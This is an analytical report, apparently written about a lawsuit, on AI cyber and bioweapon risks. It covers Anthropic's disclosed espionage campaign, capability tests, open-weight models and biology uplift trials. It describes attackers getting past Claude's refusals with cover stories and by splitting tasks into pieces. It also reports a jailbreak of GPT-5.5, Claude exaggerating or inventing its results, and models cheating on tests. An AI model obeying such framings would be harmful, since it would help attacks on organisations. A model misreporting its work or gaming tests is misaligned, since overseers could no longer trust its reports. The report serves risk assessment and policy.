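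AI developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. They train models to behave safely, limit what they can access, monitor them and shut them down when something goes wrong. Each safeguard has worked at least some of the time. OpenAI stopped its agents in July once it understood what was happening, and Anthropic's newer monitors caught behaviour that an older one had mostly missed. None of the incidents in the plaintiffs' opening paragraphs is known to have involved a model that kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. The evidence does not support the claim that current models cannot be controlled.

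The evidence does support a more serious conclusion than "not perfectly reliable". Airlines can estimate how often an engine will fail from records of many engines doing the same job, but AI developers have no comparable figure for how often an agent will do something harmful on an unfamiliar task. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take "catastrophic autonomous action". In May, they also thought that models were not yet capable enough for a fault like the tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. The company's reassurance therefore rested partly on the limits of its models' abilities, and it weakens as models become more capable.

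Researchers disagree about how long existing methods will last. In November 2025, before any of the break-ins, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by an alignment researcher, gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. The figure is explicitly a guess, and it implies that the methods will more likely than not hold up until then, though with a substantial risk of failure.

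The plaintiffs also allege in paragraph 5 that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. This overstates the present situation, given the new controls OpenAI and Anthropic announced after the summer's incidents and the training methods Anthropic now uses on every model it releases. The allegation is harder to dismiss for future models. Kutasov and colleagues call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, and Cheng points out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which is supposed to set out some of its highest-priority goals, currently has none for alignment.

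## Use of AI by people to carry out cyberattacks

In paragraph 2, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs warn of "AI-driven cyberattacks", a phrase that would include attacks people plan, in addition to break-ins that nobody ordered. They present this risk as one the companies have admitted. Their opening paragraphs don't describe any attack in which a criminal or a government used a model as a tool.

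People have used AI to carry out cyberattacks, and the Associated Press story on ABC News seems to point to one such case. The story's mention of "documented examples" of cyberattacks links to an article whose web address refers to China, hacking and Anthropic. The reporter may have chosen the link, so it doesn't show that the plaintiffs rely on that case.

### What AI speeds up

To steal data from a company, an attacker usually has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, and get the data out undetected. Much of this work is slow and repetitive, such as scanning thousands of addresses, reading unfamiliar code, trying stolen passwords and sorting through the results. An AI agent does such work quickly, and an attacker can run many agents at once against different targets.

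So far, attackers have mostly used AI to prepare attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network). Lateral movement requires attackers to make decisions in a live system they don't know well, where a mistake can alert the defenders.

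Attackers are using AI in more worrying ways, though. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score for how worrying its use of AI was, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A high score also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

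*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

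The attackers got around Claude's training against harmful requests by claiming to test defences for legitimate security firms and by dividing each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude then scanned a target, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on an intrusion, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

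Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The people still made most of the important decisions. They chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attacking, when to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

The investigation confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. So the operators had to check everything, which used up some of the time they had saved.

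Security researchers criticised the report for giving outsiders almost nothing to verify. It names no victims and lists none of the attackers' internet addresses, domains or files, which other defenders could have compared with their own records. Some researchers also doubted that the campaign was as big an advance as Anthropic suggested, since the attackers relied on familiar open-source tools and most of the attacks apparently failed. These objections are fair when applied to the 80% to 90% figure, which nobody outside Anthropic can check, but weaker against the basic claim that a group used Claude to break into real organisations. Anthropic gained some publicity from the case, but it also had to admit that a fairly simple cover story had worked on Claude.

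### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is easier to check because it lists technical traces for several of its cases. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes spies, criminals and a lone activist using similar methods.

One espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI to keep its malware hidden. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time when they identify an attacker's tools, and this method removes much of that time. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa.

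Speed mattered more to the criminals. Anthropic investigated several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. In another, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

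A group in China that included two undergraduates used AI agents to look for flaws in security products around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The group confirmed several such flaws in its own laboratory.

The activist's campaign is perhaps the best evidence of uplift. The activist, a French speaker working alone with stolen access to Claude, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and breached at least 14. The stolen data included about 140,000 records showing people's political opinions. The activist also built a dark web search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. A skilled person could have done some of this without AI, but is unlikely to have done all of it in a few months. However,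 Anthropic's view that such campaigns used to require a team is a judgement, because nobody has compared similar attackers with and without the model.

According to CyberScoop's summary, the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. Anthropic says much the same, but its cases don't quite prove this. The company chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It reports that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them, and in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

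Governments are worried too. In May New York's financial regulator told the firms it supervises to strengthen their defences. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", according to Uren (2026). These warnings are weaker evidence of the danger than the cases themselves.

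All the hackers in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which were already on general sale and would stay available under the plaintiffs' order. To justify a cap by human misuse, the plaintiffs need to show that the next models would help attackers considerably more than these do.

### How capable the models are

Tests give the plaintiffs good support on that point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this time had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

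AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. Irregular, the company whose open connections let several models out during tests, also tests models on real products. It worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network, about 20 hours' work for an expert | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
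| Cooling Tower (AISI) | A second simulated network, which no model had finished before | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws | GPT-6 Astra solved 86, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Attacks with many stages, including recovery from failures | GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% |
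| Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Avoiding detection | GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% |

The FrontierCyber result is the most worrying because the products are real. GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off a protection that is normally on, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser.

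Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The evasion scores hardly changed, although all the other scores improved. If that pattern holds, the next models will make it much easier to find a way in but not to stay hidden, and well-monitored organisations will keep an important advantage.

The scores on AISI's ranges don't measure how often a model would succeed against a real company, because the model starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber capability tests, and any cheating the testers missed could inflate a score. On the other hand, the tests behind AISI's 4.7-month estimate limit how much text a model can process, which AISI thinks understates what the models can do.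 The exact rate of progress is therefore uncertain, but the models are clearly improving.

### Restricting access to Mythos

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, so it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that a week later it released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to a wider public.

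Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to the models, including that of its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It understood that officials were concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company argued that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The shutdown was temporary, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

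Some people thought the caution was excessive. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

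The restrictions seem to have kept Mythos away from criminals. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable models in the period its September report covers. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, and failed each time. But one company's restrictions protect much less if a rival sells a comparable model with safeguards that testers can defeat in an afternoon. This is a reasonable argument for rules that bind all the leading developers, as the plaintiffs' order would, and also for rules about access, which would apply to the models that already exist.

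### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, and that the small team that maintains it left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them.

That assessment changed in early August 2026, when researchers at Calif, a security firm, used GPT-5.6 Sol to turn the bugs into a way of taking over servers without a password (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Calif told the maintainers, and a small group kept the finding secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

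News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the fix was ready. Identification numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. The next morning another company released software that already contained the fix, which gave attackers a chance to work out what it repaired. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP issued its patches.

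Many organisations expected a disaster. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that operators did this as a precaution, so the downtime doesn't show that anyone had hacked those sites.

The disaster did not happen, and on 30 October Whittaker wrote that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted". Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, has a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with Whittaker's account. By December Irei was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

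It is difficult to tell afterwards whether prevention succeeded or the alarm was false. The attack may have been too complicated for most criminals, or administrators around the world may have patched in time because they were frightened.

The PHP case is good evidence that AI can make an old, neglected bug dangerous, but poor evidence that AI is already causing catastrophic cyberattacks, because the people known to have used AI to develop the attack were trying to get the flaws fixed. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but no earlier attack has come to light.

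### The same models in defenders' hands

The companies' main reply to the charge of enabling cyberattacks is that defenders need the same abilities, because software owners can use the models to find the flaws that attackers look for. Anthropic made this argument in its report on the Chinese campaign and added that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence.

Outside evidence supports this to some extent. In May, AISI wrote that defenders were reporting significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Popular AI reported that AI helped researchers build the attack in the PHP case and also helped defenders test the fixes.

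If defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers cannot exploit it on updated machines, even with a better model. Irregular is disclosing the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found to the affected parties, so a test of attacking ability may also make some real products safer. But finding flaws does not stop attackers from using stolen passwords, deceived employees or badly configured servers, as they did in many of the attacks that Anthropic describes.

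Defenders also have to get repairs to everyone who needs them, and AI may help attackers more at that stage. When developers publish a fix before users receive it, an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 29 October experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Software makers could once count on some delay between a fix and the first attack, but that delay is disappearing.

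Over the long run, AI could well make software much safer. The next few years look more dangerous because old software is widespread and many organisations are slow to update it. The balance between attackers and defenders depends heavily on whether defenders get strong models first.

### Open-weight models and a freeze on five companies

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it privately. Its developer, Z.ai, isn't a defendant, and neither is DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer of such models. A freeze on the five defendants would leave both companies free to continue.

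On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that the earlier GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. If abilities keep doubling at AISI's rate, a gap of six or seven months means that closed models can handle tasks roughly two and a half times as long as open-weight models can.

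Open-weight models are also much harder to police. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and ban those who misuse it, but nobody can ban a person from a model on his own computer. Users can often remove a model's trained refusals too. Even without such changes, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, to finish safety work, Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By mid-October, however, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking.

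Price isn't much of an obstacle either. In AISI's tests, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

A delay of half a year is valuable if defenders use it, so Uren goes a little too far in concluding that the progress of open-weight models makes the debate about restricting Mythos moot. AISI treats this delay as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

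A freeze on the five companies would use up that time. If open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, by about May or June 2027 their models would match the best closed models on sale on 12 November 2026, the date of the proposed ceiling. After that, attackers could have better tools than defenders who rely on American companies, and the attackers would have less reason to use a service that can detect and ban them. The companies' unreleased models might raise the ceiling somewhat, but that would only postpone the problem.

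This assumes that developers behind the frontier can keep advancing after the leaders stop. Some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and Anthropic reports one illicit attempt involving a model of its Fable or Mythos class. If the Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, a freeze would slow them too, and the most dangerous abilities would reach everyone later. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The freeze would also give defenders more time to repair old software with the models they already have.

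A freeze limited to these five companies would probably delay the most powerful hacking tools by some months, and perhaps longer if distillation matters a great deal. It would not affect the models that attackers are using now. Tighter limits on access to hacking abilities, safeguards that withstand more than six hours of testing, and faster patching would address those attacks more directly, without requiring any company to stop building better models.

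## Use of AI to develop biological weapons

In paragraph 2, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that the companies' technology risks "enabling" bioweapons. Public Citizen's headline uses the stronger word "proliferate", which overstates the evidence because nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model helped anyone make a biological weapon. The claim that AI could enable such weapons is much harder to dismiss.

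### From an answer to a weapon

A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone releases to harm people, animals or crops. To make and use one, an attacker has to know what to do, obtain materials and equipment, carry out delicate laboratory work, produce enough of the agent, and release it in a way that causes harm. Failure at any stage can end the attempt.

AI can help most directly with knowledge. It can also suggest why an experiment failed, but it can't supply a sample or give a beginner manual skill. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the know-how that people usually gain by working in a laboratory. Much of the debate about AI and bioweapons is about how effectively a lack of this knowledge prevents beginners from making them.

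Help at one stage may matter less than it seems. In a hypothetical case where an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of the five stages, the chance of completing all of them is about 3%. Perfect help with one stage would double that to about 6%, while modest help that raised the chance at every stage to 60% would increase it to nearly 8%. These figures are only illustrative because real stages aren't independent, but a model that is slightly useful throughout could be more dangerous than one that is excellent at answering questions about viruses.

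AI agents may make it more likely that people get help at several stages of developing a biological weapon. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can run specialised biology software for people who couldn't use it themselves. They could also let experts generate and test far more designs, and help people remove the software's safeguards.

### Anthropic's five cases

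The best public evidence about real users comes from Anthropic's September threat report. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. All of the scientists got around controls meant to block access to Claude from certain countries.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Helped edit later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
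| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data for several weeks | Confined the researcher to weaker models |
| How poxviruses disable the immune system | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour | Let the work through |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and a design system | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Let most of the work through |

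The chikungunya case shows how hard it is to keep a determined user out. The virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The researchers seemed to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute.

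Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. It banned the accounts and told other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented the task as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude later helped edit documents from the chikungunya research. The documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

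The safeguards worked better in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judges that the help was mainly clerical and that the research was at a very early stage. Its estimate of how much Claude helped is plausible given how weak those models are, though nobody outside the company can check it.

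In the other three cases the classifier mostly worked as Anthropic intended, which may be more worrying than a malfunction. Anthropic built it to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons capable of mass harm. The poxvirus application was about weakening a virus, and the venom project aimed to develop painkillers and other medicines. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous, but a filter that blocked all such work would also block much medical research. Anthropic concludes that it has to check who its users are as well as what they ask.

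Nobody has shown what any of the five research programmes was for. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and it explicitly does not claim that they intended harm. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, describing "an incredibly nuanced situation", which is much less definite than the headline. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* is worded more carefully, but "blocked" overstates what the safeguards did, since they let most of the work through in three of the five cases.

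Even the scientists' own intentions might not show whether their work served a weapons programme. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions in progress reports vague. That is suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as protecting unpublished results.

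It is also unclear what the projects achieved, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of them produced a more dangerous organism or a working weapon. The company also searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presents its findings as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of persistent, covert use by researchers connected with such states. The cases support that conclusion well, but they don't show whether AI would help a terrorist with no scientific training, which is the danger most uplift studies try to measure.

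### Examinations that models pass

Models have outscored experts on written biology tests for more than a year. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Many models have outscored human experts since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Beam, a new model, answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%. Only one percentage point separated the top five, so the test no longer distinguishes the best models very well.

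These scores show that models have a lot of relevant knowledge, but an attacker has to do more than answer questions. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses how far such tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a harder test, asks models for complete plans for molecular cloning, a routine way of assembling and copying DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, scored 30.6% overall. On the tasks that required a full laboratory procedure, it passed 27% of the time, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts each. It often failed because it omitted a check that an experienced biologist would make automatically, and rarely because it lacked basic knowledge. The model may therefore be much more useful to an expert, who could correct the omission quickly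 and use the rest of the plan, than to a beginner, who might not notice it.

### Trials with beginners

The two main studies of uplift in beginners compared people who used models from 2025 with people who had only the internet. The studies' results were very different.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 people on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

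The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did using them, which suggests the uplift could grow as people learn to use AI better, even if the models stay the same. However, the study was small, and only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. 77 randomly chosen participants had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. The assessors did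 not know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial did not detect a difference between the groups, but that doesn't prove there was none. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

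Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

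Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. But it was harder in that they had fixed hours, could not study at home, and got only four hours of training in using AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the defendants. According to Hong and colleagues, who registered their main measure in advance, the Forum had no authority over the trial's design.

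### Bad advice or clumsy hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and AI conversations and finds a less reassuring explanation for the null result than a lack of hands-on skill. Many people had taken the result as evidence that beginners fail because they lack that skill, which would be reassuring because better models wouldn't necessarily provide it.

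They looked at the task of assembling DNA, in which participants had to choose the right components and method before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had been ready to start it.

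So some of the failures that looked like clumsiness began with a wrong choice during planning, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse with badly written questions, the kind beginners tend to ask. They admit that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

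Their analysis is a good reason not to apply the null result to current models, but it is not evidence that current models would produce a large effect. Testing that would require repeating the trial. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing such trials as something for the future, so the best laboratory evidence is more than a year old, while models improve every few months.

| Evidence | Models | People | Main result |
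|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 57 beginners at computers | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 | 153 beginners in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Anthropic's crop-disease exercise | Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Six biologists, each with an AI expert | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
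| *BenchBench-Cloning* | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | None | 30.6% on complete cloning plans |

### Help for trained scientists

The crop-disease exercise in the table comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June. The company asked six teams to use Mythos 5 to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team had a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. In 16 hours, two of the three teams without a specialist produced better and more feasible plans than any of the three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

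Anthropic considers this its strongest sign that the model could replace rare expertise. It is alarming because a state or a well-funded group might be able to hire ordinary biologists but not a world authority. However, there were only six teams and no group without AI, so the time saved is an estimate. The teams' plans were also meant to protect a crop, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

In other trials, biologists tried to use Mythos 5 to plan attacks. They rated their plans as largely feasible, but self-ratings are weak evidence. Anthropic also found that the model was poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. Its chemists noticed that the model gave invented figures with the same confidence as real ones, so they had to recalculate everything, which probably takes more skill than a lone beginner has.

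The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. This would fit Anthropic's exercise, and is a reason to worry more about the scientists in its threat report than about the average chatbot user. But there is much less laboratory evidence about trained scientists than about beginners.

### Why developers act before they have proof

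Anthropic defines two levels of danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 had passed the lower threshold, but decided to treat the model as though it had. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

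OpenAI uses a similar approach. A model reaches its "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level to GPT-5, though it said in the model's system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High.

These labels are therefore decisions about how to act under uncertainty, and don't mean that the company has measured the ability in question. The laboratory trial's results, for example, don't establish that AI helps beginners, but they also can't rule out that it more than doubles their chances. Someone who has to prove uplift couldn't do so with those results, but a developer that has to rule it out would still have to apply safeguards.

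Waiting for proof would be a poor policy, because the trial took eight weeks and its results appeared about six months later, when the companies already had newer models. Leaving out a needed filter could contribute to an epidemic, which is far worse than annoying biologists with an unnecessary one. GovAI also recommends that companies develop safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them.

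Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and has described the decision as precautionary. Anthropic says in its threat report that Opus 4 was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the protections were meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

For its newest models, however, Anthropic no longer says only that it cannot rule out a danger. It believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This assessment by a defendant supports the plaintiffs' use of "enabling" much better than a precautionary label does. It is still a judgement about what the model could do, based on exercises like the one with the rice fungus.

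MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision, wants Anthropic to develop new tests for the higher threshold, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. This seems reasonable, because Anthropic decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and crossing it would make the model harder to sell.

### How well the safeguards hold

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has classifiers that restrict its use for advanced biology. When they detect a sensitive question in Anthropic's own apps, the system passes it to the latest Opus model. Vetted scientists can apply for fuller access. Anthropic thinks these measures keep the risk of new biological weapons low, though higher than for any earlier model.

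The filters were too broad at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. The change should help people who want to understand a blood test. It also shows how much a company can alter a safeguard on its own authority, while outsiders have little way to tell whether the safeguard has become less protective.

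Passing a question to an Opus model doesn't always prevent the user from getting substantial help. Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus application in about an hour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, but a model that fits that description can still be very capable.

The other companies' safeguards are harder to compare. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Google sets formal thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that Meta claims its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. That rate depends on the test questions, and the model may refuse much less often when someone presents the work as vaccine research or divides it into innocent-looking pieces.

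SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without the outer layer of protection, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of how different mutations might affect a virus's pandemic potential. SecureBio also found limitations in the model's judgement. The best systems on its safeguard test use protections both inside and outside the model and refuse more than 90% of high-risk questions.

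Stealing a model's weights would defeat its outer protections completely. Anthropic believes that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance through such theft, though it doesn't think these states are currently prioritising this. The plaintiffs could make good use of this admission because a model can be stolen even if the company never releases it, which supports limiting development as well as release.

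### Amodei's warning to the Senate

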